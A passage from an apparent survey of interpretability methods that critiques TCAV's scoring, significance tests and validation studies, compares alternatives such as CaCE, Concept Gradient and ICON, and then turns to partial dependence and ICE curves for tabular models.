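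*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the CAVs from different layers into one global vector. It compresses each layer's CAV to a common size, trains a small network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together, and then fuses them. A decoder for each layer turns the global vector back into a direction in that layer, and the usual count of positive sensitivities gives the score.

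The fusion step's training penalizes variance in the TCAV scores across layers, and this penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the directions close to the originals. Agreement between layers is therefore not evidence that the network treats the concept the same way throughout. He and colleagues describe high scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" on zebras as spurious, but a network could well respond to those textures at some layers. If it does, smoothing the scores would hide a real property of the network.

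### Signs and sizes

The TCAV score counts sensitivities of 1.8 and 0.4 equally because both are positive. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every zebra picture has a score of 1, while one with a sensitivity of 5 for half the pictures and −0.001 for the rest has a score of 0.5. A concept that never affects the logit has a score of 0, the same as one that always lowers it, because a sensitivity of zero is not positive.

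Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they mention that a different measure could include magnitude. The simplest such measure is the average sensitivity, which is 0.44 in the example. The average can also mislead, because sensitivities of 3 and −3 cancel out, so it helps to report both the count and the average.

Captum, a library of interpretability tools for PyTorch, does this. Its tutorial *TCAV Image* tests "striped" on 50 zebra pictures at three layers of GoogLeNet, using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between a baseline and the picture. With two different sets of random photographs, the share of positive results was at least 0.98 at every layer. At one layer, the direction of the effect was stable, with a share of 1 for both sets, but its measured magnitude fell from 2.20 to 1.08 when the random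 photographs changed.

Near zero, the sign is unstable too, which is why Wenkmann and Garreau found that extra random examples often fail to steady the score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the abrupt change from 0 to 1 with a smooth one. For a class with $m$ pictures, their score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = z_i^{\top} \Sigma \, z_i.$$

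Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of picture $i$, $z_i$ is its gradient, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the CAV, which describes how much the CAV would vary if the analyst collected new examples. Therefore $\tau_i$ is the standard error of the sensitivity. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how steeply the score changes, and a very large value gives the original count. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming bell-shaped errors and no prior expectation about its value.

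Suppose that in the example the two entries of the CAV have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The five standardised sensitivities are then 3.00, 0.89, −0.71, −0.71 and 3.00. The corresponding terms are 0.999, 0.814, 0.240, 0.240 and 0.999, and their average is 0.66. The pictures with sensitivities of 1.8 and 0.6 receive the same value because the larger sensitivity also has a larger error. With this setting, the score measures confidence in the sign of an effect, so an analyst who wants its size still needs the sensitivities. Some of the instability also remains, because if a picture's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples go into the CAV.

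This approach leads Schnoor and colleagues to recommend using all the examples for one CAV, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing them among several CAVs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, with $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the single CAV's smooth score has no larger variance than the average score from $s$ CAVs that each use a share of the examples, and the same expected value. The proof assumes bell-shaped errors, a known covariance matrix, and a single CAV equal to the average of the other $s$. That last condition holds exactly for a difference of means computed from sets of equal size, but generally not for logistic regression. Averaging several runs still makes sense for analysts who keep the original count.

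### The significance test

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs with a significance test. They retrain the CAV against new random sets, typically 500 times, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. The null hypothesis is that their mean is 0.5. For $R$ runs with mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}.$$

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and set that number to two. Many studies run far more tests. A study with 20 concepts, five classes and four layers runs 400, and about ten of those would pass a threshold of 0.025 by chance alone.

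The analyst chooses the number of runs, $R$, and this choice can determine whether the result is significant. If the scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then 20 runs give a $t$ of 0.67, which is far from significant. With 500 runs, $t$ is 3.35 and the p-value is about 0.001. Given enough runs, any mean other than exactly 0.5 becomes significant, so passing the test does not show that the concept matters much.

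A deeper problem is that all the runs share the same concept pictures. If these pictures happen to give a direction that raises the logit, all 500 scores are too high together. The variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{T}) = \sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{R},$$

where $\sigma_C$ describes the variation between sets of concept pictures and $\sigma_N$ the variation between random sets. The t-test can detect only the second part. If $\sigma_C$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_N$ is 0.2, the test with 500 runs uses a standard error of 0.009, when the real uncertainty is about 0.1. A mean of 0.53 is then well within the range of chance.

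A significant result therefore applies to one particular collection of striped pictures, and extending it to stripes in general requires new concept pictures. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* describes a design that comes closer to this by using new concept and random sets in each of its 20 runs. It also estimates the neutral value as the mean of 20 runs that compare one fixed random set with others, and subtracts it from the concept's mean. This is a sensible precaution because a fixed random set has accidental features of its own, so its scores may not average 0.5.

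The released TCAV code makes a different comparison from the one in the paper. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, runs a two-sample t-test between the concept's scores and the scores of random concepts at the same layer. The two tests can disagree. If 20 concept scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the paper's test against 0.5 gives a $t$ of 8.9. Comparing the same scores with those of 20 random concepts that have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a $t$ of only 1.5, which is not significant. The function uses a threshold of 0.05 and does not correct for multiple tests. It also draws every non-significant result as a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk, which a careless reader could mistake for a strong negative effect. The instructions published with the code include an example with two random runs, far too few for a serious test.

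Captum's tutorial tests significance by comparing the scores of "striped" with those of the random sets used to train the same CAVs. The two scores in each pair sum to 1, for example 0.98 and 0.02, so the random scores add no information. With equal numbers in both groups, $t$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times its value in the test against 0.5, which makes results look more certain than they are. In another library, PyTorch Concepts, the documentation of *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* describes the test as a comparison with CAVs fitted to random labels and leaves it to the user. A report that a concept "passed the TCAV significance test" therefore means little unless it specifies the comparison, the number of runs and whether the concept pictures changed between runs.

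None of these tests guards against a biased choice of negative examples. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) notes that the "non-concept" data are rather arbitrary and that the score may depend strongly on them, and it considers how an attacker could push the score towards 0 or 1. If all the random sets came from the same biased source, the scores would be consistent across runs and could easily pass the tests.

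### From a small step to a whole concept

A derivative describes an infinitesimal step, and a larger step can have the opposite effect. In the worked example, a step of length $t$ along the CAV changes the logit by $St + 0.48t^2$, where the second term comes from the product $a_1 a_2$. For the picture at $(-1, 0)$, the sensitivity is −0.4, yet a step of length one raises the logit by 0.08. For the picture at $(0, -1)$, the same step raises it by 0.28. Counting with steps of length one would therefore give 5/5 instead of 3/5.

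TCAV computes a classifier's response to a change in its activations, while most people who ask whether stripes matter have a change to the picture in mind. Painting stripes on an animal can move the activations in a different direction from the CAV, so even a long step along the CAV is not equivalent to painting them. A step along the CAV may also lead to activations that no real picture produces.

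Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure for the second kind of change. Let $f(I)$ be the classifier's output for an image $I$, and let $C_0$ equal 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)],$$

where $g$ is the process that produces the images and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over them. The notation $do(C_0 = 1)$ means putting the concept into the image while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting images that already contain it. If bicycles and cars often appear together in photographs, pictures with cars will receive higher bicycle scores on average, even if editing out the cars would leave those scores unchanged.

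Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, and the rest were green. If there are as many horizontal bars as vertical ones, 60% of the red bars are horizontal but only 40% of the green ones, so even a perfect classifier that ignores colour gives red bars an average "horizontal" score 0.2 higher. The measured difference was 0.21. When Goyal and colleagues changed only the colour of each bar, the output did not change on average, so the causal effect was 0.00. The TCAV score was 0.76. TCAV uses a different scale, on which 0.5 is neutral, and a high score is compatible with sensitivities too small to affect the output, but the score would still mislead anyone who read it as the importance of colour.

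Changing one property of a real photograph is harder. Goyal and colleagues approximate the change with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that takes the class and the concept as inputs along with its latent dimensions. They train it on the classifier's own training data and estimate the effect in two ways:

- Dec-CaCE draws random latent values, generates one image with the concept and one without it, and compares the classifier's outputs.
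- EncDec-CaCE infers the latent values of an existing image and generates a version with the concept switched.

In one example of EncDec-CaCE, a classifier assigned a 0.88 probability of being a woman to a face with glasses and 0.40 to the generated version without glasses, so the estimated effect for that image was 0.48.

Both estimates depend on how well the generative model separates the concept from everything else. If cars usually accompany bicycles in the training data, the model may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. On the coloured bars, where the true effects were known, Dec-CaCE was close, estimating an effect of 0.58 as 0.59 and one of 0.39 as 0.44. EncDec-CaCE estimated the same effects as 0.30 and 0.04, so it nearly missed the second.

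Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for when the true effect of a concept is unknown. The estimated effect of the class label should be large, and that of a meaningless random label should be close to zero. They acknowledge that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. The definition of the effect also assumes that one concept can change alone, which fails for concepts that exclude each other.

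### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues keep the idea of a small step but drop the assumption that a concept has a single direction. They represent the concept by a function $g$, which maps activations to the degree to which the concept is present. In practice, they obtain $g$ by training a copy of the network further to predict concept labels. For one concept and one class, with $f$ as the class's output, the Concept Gradient is

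$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}.$$

The shortest step that raises the concept by a small amount $\delta$ is $\delta \, \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|^2$. Taking its dot product with $\nabla f$ and dividing by $\delta$ gives $\nabla f \cdot \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|^2$, the change in the output per unit of the concept. If $g$ is linear, its gradient is a fixed vector like a CAV, and the result has the same sign as the conceptual sensitivity, so the TCAV score is unchanged.

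If the concept function is curved, the concept's direction depends on the input. Suppose the concept in the worked example is $g = a_1 a_2$. At $(1, 1)$, the concept grows when both activations rise, and the Concept Gradient is 1.5. At $(1, -1)$, it grows when $a_1$ falls and $a_2$ rises, and the Concept Gradient is −0.5. The CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ gave a positive sensitivity at both points.

The choice of denominator can change which concept has the larger sensitivity. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is $10h_0 + h_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = 100h_0$ and $c_1 = h_1$. One unit of $c_0$ changes the output by 0.1, and one unit of $c_1$ changes it by 1. Scaling each concept vector to length one, as TCAV does, gives sensitivities of 10 and 1, which reverses the order. In a trained network, however, they found almost no difference between several ways of scaling.

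For several concepts at once, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \nabla g(x)^{\dagger} \, \nabla f(x),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that have none. This version estimates the effect of each concept with the others held fixed, which can produce surprising results for overlapping concepts. Suppose the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Taken separately, both have a positive effect, of 1 and about 1.09. Taken together, their effects are −9 and 10, because raising $c_0$ while holding $c_1$ fixed forces $x_1$ down by ten times as much. Neither answer is wrong, but they answer different questions, and an analyst has to decide which one is meant.

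Concept Gradient requires a good concept model, but a copy of the network can learn the concept from information that the original classifier does not use for the class. To limit this, Bai and colleagues recommend using the latest layer from which the copy can still predict the concept accurately, since later layers contain less irrelevant information. Like a CAV, the copy can also learn a correlated feature instead of the concept. Concept Gradient also still computes a derivative, not the effect of changing the concept completely.

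The clearest evidence for Concept Gradient comes from a small artificial problem with a known answer, in which each concept was a sine function of one input and the target was a weighted sum of the concepts. Concept Gradient's mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. Bai and colleagues also ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour, for bird photographs. In Inception v3, Concept Gradient's top 30 included 98% of the attributes labelled as present, compared with 73% for TCAV. A method scores well on this test if it ranks the labelled attributes highly, but a classifier might recognise a species from two or three of those attributes and ignore the rest.

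## Whether TCAV scores track what a classifier uses

A TCAV score describes how a class's logit responds to a small step along a learned direction. Analysts usually want to know something broader, such as whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. To test how well the score indicates this, researchers control a classifier's training data so that they know, at least roughly, which concepts it could have learned to use.

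### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran the first test of this kind. They wrote a caption into each picture in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise the object, the word or both. They then trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". At a noise level of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures.

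To find out which cue each network relied on, the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. A network that had learned to recognise the objects should still do well on these, while one that had learned to read the captions should do badly. They then made CAVs for the image concept from each class's pictures, and for the caption concept from pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

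For cabs, the networks did well without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept was high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept rose with the noise level, as expected if unreliable captions make a network rely more on the object itself. Kim and colleagues concluded that the scores closely matched the approximate ground truth.

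This small test compared four networks on two classes, since the paper describes no results for zebras. Kim and colleagues judged the match from plots and did not calculate a measure of agreement. The known answer was also rough. High accuracy without captions shows that the object alone is enough for the network, but a network that used both cues could be equally accurate. Captions are also an easy case because they occupy their own strip of the picture, whereas stripes, hooves and savannah grass appear together in most photographs of zebras.

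### What people can read from an explanation

Kim and colleagues used the same pictures to test saliency maps on 50 crowd workers. They chose two of the networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and one with fully random ones. Each worker judged only one network, in six tasks that covered three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network.

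The maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers saw no significant difference between the two concepts or rated the wrong one higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The workers never saw any TCAV results, so the study is evidence against two kinds of saliency map but cannot show that people understand TCAV scores better. A direct comparison would have required showing the scores to a second group of workers and asking them the same questions.

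A later experiment came closer to testing this. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Everyone received basic facts about the network. One group also saw concept scores for the whole class, from a modified version of TCAV, and another saw these plus concept scores for each picture. Average accuracy was 69% with only the basic facts, 65% with class-wide scores and 82% with both kinds of score.

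Class-wide scores like TCAV's therefore did not help. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task put these scores at a disadvantage, because participants had to predict single pictures and many of the pictures were unusual, such as one of a cross between a donkey and a zebra. The experiment did not test whether the scores help an engineer who wants to know if a class has a general bias.

People can also struggle to recognize the concepts used in an explanation. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran a study with 125 crowd workers. They presented explanations as weighted sums of concepts and asked the workers to mark which concepts they saw in each picture. The workers found 72% of the concepts present when choosing from a list of 8, but 57% when choosing from a list of 32. With 8 concepts, they picked the network's answer from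 four options 65% of the time, compared with 60% for workers who had seen only example pictures. These explanations were not TCAV scores, but readers of a TCAV report on dozens of concepts would face a similar task.

### Stripes, aprons and eye scans

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results agreed with common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, Siberian huskies for dogsleds and arms for dumbbells. Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", a link that an earlier study had found by other means. Race had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while stripes already mattered in earlier layers.

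These results are less informative than the caption experiment because nobody knew the correct answers for these networks. Agreement with common sense is weak support, since a method that only recorded which concepts appear with a class in photographs would also link red with fire engines. The high score in the apron result has at least two possible explanations. The network may respond to the women who wear aprons in its training pictures, or it may respond only to the apron, while the CAV for "female" has picked up some features of clothing. Telling these apart would require pictures in which the wearer changes and the apron stays the same.

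Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, aneurysms scored fairly high, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The one medical expert they consulted found the result useful for explaining this confusion, and said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

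The score was useful because it gave her a specific hypothesis about an error, but the study did not test whether her correction would work. The reasoning also has a gap. A high score for grade 1 means that a step towards the aneurysm concept raises the grade 1 logit. The network predicts grade 2 when the grade 2 logit is higher, so the aneurysms can explain the mistake only if they raise that logit even more. If they do, weakening their effect on grade 1 alone could make the confusion worse. A simple first check would be to compare the sensitivities of the two logits on the misgraded pictures.

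*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, describes the use of TCAV in that field as still largely confined to research. It also warns that the method's reliability depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the concept examples.

### Concepts that a classifier encodes but ignores

The caption experiment showed that TCAV can detect a concept that a network uses. Later studies tested whether it also gives a neutral score to a concept that the network ignores. Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on images of coloured bars, where the class depended only on orientation. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, even though changing a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction. When colour and orientation were independent, the score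 correctly showed that colour was unimportant. They attributed the misleading score to the correlation in the data and proposed CaCE to address it.

Their result also casts doubt on benchmarks that infer the right answer from correlations in the data. *E-TCAV* uses a collection of celebrity portraits this way. It argues that a network trained on hair colour may learn neckties as a shortcut, so the score of "necktie" for blond hair should be low. But the network trained on the bars had a comparable shortcut available and did not use it. Such a benchmark can show that a score agrees with the data, but the network may have learned something else.

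Schrouff and colleagues found that balanced data does not always solve the problem. They trained a network on bars whose colour was independent of their orientation, and it identified the orientation of every test bar correctly. TCAV still indicated a significant effect of colour at two of the three layers. The effect was positive at the first two layers and negative at the third. Been Kim and James Wexler, who had worked on the original TCAV paper, co-wrote the study.

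They repeated the test with photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, training one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An object concept should therefore score near 1 in the first network and near 0.5 in the second. But irrelevant concepts often scored close to 0 or 1, and these scores flipped from one extreme to the other when the researchers resampled the concept examples. This can happen because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a slight change in the CAV's direction can reverse the signs of many tiny sensitivities at once.

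To address this, Schrouff and colleagues propose integrated conceptual sensitivity. The method averages the sensitivity along a straight line from the activations of a baseline, such as a black image, to those of the picture. It then multiplies this average by the distance between the two points in the direction of the CAV. Averaging the results over many pictures gives a score for the class. Irrelevant concepts had scores close to zero.

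They used this measure to re-examine possible racial bias in the class "basketball", which Kim and colleagues had reported in a different network. The ordinary TCAV scores were 0.85 for gender, 0.91 for race, and 1 for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey. With the new measure, gender and race were indistinguishable from CAVs trained on shuffled labels, while the ball had the largest effect. Schrouff and colleagues add that this does not prove the network unbiased. The measure depends on the choice of baseline, and with few concept pictures and a large layer it can fall almost to zero even for relevant concepts. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures reduced this problem.

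Smoothing the count of signs is a smaller change. Schnoor and colleagues found that their smooth score ranked concepts almost exactly as the original score did, so smoothing does not correct a ranking that puts a concept the classifier ignores at the top.

Pahde and colleagues trace part of the problem to the CAV. In a simulated example where the classifier ignored the concept, sensitivity along an ordinary CAV depended on the direction of unrelated variation in the data, while sensitivity along their pattern-based CAV stayed at zero.

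A more recent test suggests that this remedy is not enough in a full-sized network. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial microscope-lens marks into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network without these marks, then examined it on test sets in which the marks were increasingly associated with melanoma. To compare methods, they expressed each TCAV score's distance from 0.5 as a share of the total for nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. The marks' share stayed high for both ordinary and pattern-based CAVs, although the network could not have learned the marks as a shortcut.

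The same happened with timestamps, which appeared in none of the training sets. The share for ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets, while the share for pattern-based CAVs stayed at about 9%. An equal division among the 18 items would give each 5.6%. Pahde also co-wrote this study, so the result comes partly from the group that proposed pattern-based CAVs.

TCAV could be defended here, because a network that has never seen a lens mark may still react to one, as it may to any other unfamiliar shape. Its logit could then be sensitive to the mark, and a score far from 0.5 would correctly reflect that. The score would be wrong only as evidence that the network had learned a shortcut, which is how an auditor would probably read it.

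Rane and colleagues test concepts jointly instead of separately. Their method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among the supplied concepts and the class labels, and assigns any overlap to the strongest contributor. It also reports how much variation remains unexplained, which can help an analyst notice that an important concept is missing from the list. ICON gave less than 1% to both artifacts when the network had not trained on them. In networks trained with the lens marks, the marks' share rose as they became more common in the training data, reaching 43% of the explained variation at the logits.

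ICON also came closest to the known answers in simulated images at the two hidden layers that Rane and colleagues examined. But in that test they defined a concept's true importance as its share of a layer's variation, which ICON estimates but TCAV does not. They acknowledge that this difference accounts for part of TCAV's error. ICON also assumes that a layer represents concepts linearly, and it measures correlations without changing any inputs.

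The ICON paper recommends checking the method's findings by other means. For example, ICON attributed a brain-scan classifier's predictions of binge drinking mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An analyst with access to the training data could test a suspicious TCAV score in the same way.

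### Known targets in melanoma classifiers

A method that finds artificial features such as lens marks and captions may still miss the signs doctors care about. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* tests TCAV on clinical signs in skin images. The study used 16 classifiers, each trained to detect one of four signs. It paired every image that had a high value for the target sign with one that had a low value but similar values for the six other signs on a medical checklist, so that those other signs would not reveal the answer.

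TCAV passed the test for a classifier if, in at least six of eight settings, the target sign had the highest average score and differed significantly from random CAVs. It passed for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 classifiers and none of the four vision transformers, a newer design, for a total of 11 out of 16.

Two other methods found the target in all 16 classifiers. One used a generative model to increase a sign in an image and recorded the change in the logit. The other was a simple regression that predicted the logit from measured signs and colour. The matched images made the regression's task easy by removing most of the correlations between signs that would normally confound it.

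Captum, the PyTorch library, did worse with its default settings and found none of the three targets tested. Nearly 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, which happens automatically at some of the layers it used. The scores from the authors' own implementation also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. TCAV's concept rankings had an average correlation of 0.32 between such networks, compared with 0.88 for the method that changed the images.

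TCAV also passed one test that it should arguably have failed. The test used an earlier classifier, trained to separate images with high and low values for "blue-whitish veil". The two groups of images were not matched on the other signs. Because the veil was rare, the groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV still identified the veil as the most important concept, because its concept examples came from the same flawed labels as the classifier's training data. A test with a known answer is therefore useful only if the researchers have checked that no other concept could produce that answer.

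The paper recommends training matched classifiers of the same type as the one being examined, along with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. If TCAV cannot find a known target in the matched classifiers, or finds strong effects in the shuffled-label ones, its scores for the real classifier deserve little trust. These checks require extra training and labels for many concepts, which makes TCAV less convenient. In the melanoma study, another network had predicted the labels for the signs, so even the known targets were imperfect. The paper limits its conclusions to the versions of TCAV and the layers it tested, and notes that pattern-based CAVs might do better.

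### The choice of example pictures

Kim and colleagues present the freedom to take concept examples from anywhere as an advantage. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the source matters by making CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. Both sets of CAVs separated the concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1, meaning that they were nearly at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

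Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data, and admit that few suitable collections exist. This advice conflicts with the practice of gathering 30 pictures from a search engine.

The study used TCAV on only one network and compared the directions of the CAVs, not their scores. Two CAVs at right angles can still give the same result for a class. For example, if the gradient is $(1, 1)$, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a sensitivity of 1. The low similarities show that two analysts may be testing very different things under the name "rock", but they don't show how often the analysts' scores would differ.

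A second concern is that a network may recognise a class more easily than the concepts used to explain it. On a measure of accuracy adjusted for how common each item is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In another concept-based method's explanation of "bathroom", all five leading concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The comparison favours the classes somewhat, because the network was trained on them directly, while a simple linear classifier had to detect the concepts from another network's activations. A network could also use faint evidence of a toilet without being able to detect toilets reliably.

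Some of the errors come from the surroundings in the example pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines pictures that a concept's linear classifier wrongly accepts, and finds that skies seem to count as evidence for "building", and roads and buildings as evidence for "car". It proposes making a second CAV from such mistakes and removing its direction from the first. Images generated from the corrected CAVs usually show the concept more clearly, but this does not establish that the resulting TCAV scores are more accurate.

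These errors are accidental, but someone can also distort TCAV results deliberately, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) and *Concept activation vectors* show.

### Reading high and neutral scores

Suppose "striped" has a score of 0.95 for zebras at one layer, and the result is stable across different random pictures. Then, for 95% of these zebra pictures, a small step at that layer along the direction learned from these striped examples raises the zebra logit. If the result also holds at other layers and with a second collection of striped pictures, the analyst has good reason to investigate whether the classifier relies on stripes. The score alone does not establish that it does, that stripes matter more than a concept with a score of 0.8, or that a zebra without stripes would get a different label.

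A score near 0.5 is even easier to misread. Wenkmann and Garreau describe it as the absence of a consistent directional influence, but the concept may still influence the classifier. If the concept "female" strongly raises the "apron" logit for half the pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half, the score is 0.5. An average over several runs is also 0.5 when half the runs give 0 and the other half give 1.

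The CAV can also miss a concept that the network relies on. Pahde and colleagues used computer-drawn birds in which the wing was the only reliable clue to one class. For some of these birds, noise in an ordinary CAV outweighed the positive sensitivity at the wing and made the total sensitivity negative. A neutral score for gender therefore doesn't show that a classifier is free of gender bias. To test for that bias, an auditor has to change only the gender of the people in the pictures and compare the outputs.

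## Changing input features and watching the prediction

An auditor who wants to change only one property of a photograph needs a generative model or carefully matched pictures. If the classifier takes a table as input, the auditor can just edit one cell, because the property has its own column. Prospector and the What-If Tool both rely on such edits. They treat the classifier as a black box, so they work with neural networks, collections of decision trees and many other kinds of model.

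### Dragging a patient's values

Prospector displays a patient as a list of horizontal bars, one per feature, each with a draggable round marker at the patient's value. The colour along each bar shows the predicted risk at every value of that feature, so the user can see where the risk changes before moving a marker. If the tool has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out, and a marker dropped on one snaps back to the last possible value.

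Hospital databases contain far more features than fit on a screen. Perer puts the number at tens of thousands in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, a set of slides on clinical tools. Users can therefore sort the bars by the model's feature weights, if it has any, by each feature's importance to this patient's prediction, or by which changes would be most effective. With the last option, a white circle on each bar marks a suggested new value. For a high-risk patient, the top of the list then shows which single changes would lower the predicted risk most.

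In an example from Perer's slides, a patient's predicted risk falls from 0.95 to 0.45 when body mass index (BMI) goes from 22 to 20 and glucose from 160 to 140. Both values change at once, so the example doesn't show how much each contributed. A user could investigate this by moving one marker at a time.

### Average curves and individual curves

Prospector's plots for the whole dataset use partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For a feature $f$ and a value $v$, the definition is

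$$\mathrm{pdp}_f(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{pred}\left(x_i^{f \leftarrow v}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of rows, $\mathrm{pred}$ is the model's prediction, and $x_i^{f \leftarrow v}$ is row $i$ with feature $f$ set to $v$ and everything else unchanged. To find the partial dependence at a glucose level of 140, the tool sets every patient's glucose to 140, runs the model on all the altered rows and averages the results. Repeating this for other levels gives a curve.

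Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.1 for everyone and adds 0.5 if glucose is at least 126 and BMI is at least 30. For three patients, the predictions are:

| Patient's BMI | Risk at glucose 100 | Risk at glucose 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.27 |

As glucose rises, one patient's predicted risk jumps to 0.6 and the other two patients' risks do not change. The partial dependence curve averages the three, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.27, which looks like a moderate effect on everyone. The curve also depends on which patients are in the dataset. If they had BMIs of 31, 33 and 35, the same model would give an average of 0.6 at glucose 140.

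*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) shows such differences by drawing an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each row. In the example, two of these curves are flat and the third has a step at 126. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

Averaging can hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 records from the formula

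$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2 \, \mathbb{1}_{X_3 \geq 0} + \varepsilon,$$

where each $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \geq 0}$ equals 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Raising $X_2$ by one unit therefore lowers $Y$ by 5 in about half of the records and raises it by 5 in the rest. They trained a model on these records, and its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ had no influence. The individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

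Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of house prices in Boston districts. On average, the age of the homes hardly affected the predicted price. The individual curves started at very different prices, which made their slopes hard to compare, so they shifted all the curves to start from zero. The shifted curves differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Greater age tended to raise the predicted price in districts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to lower it in the others.

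With thousands of rows, individual curves overlap and become hard to read. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) groups similar curves automatically and describes each group with a rule. For a model of bicycle hire, one rule might be that warm weather raises demand at weekends but matters less on weekdays. When a model has many features, the number of plots also becomes a problem, so *PDPilot* lets users rank and filter them.

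Individual curves still change only one feature at a time. Suppose the patient with a BMI of 22 has a glucose level of 100. In the example model, dragging glucose to 140 leaves the risk at 0.1, and so does dragging BMI to 35. The risk rises to 0.6 only after both changes. Prospector lets the user move both markers, but neither bar would show that the combination matters, because each is a single colour.

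### A dip at the average glucose level

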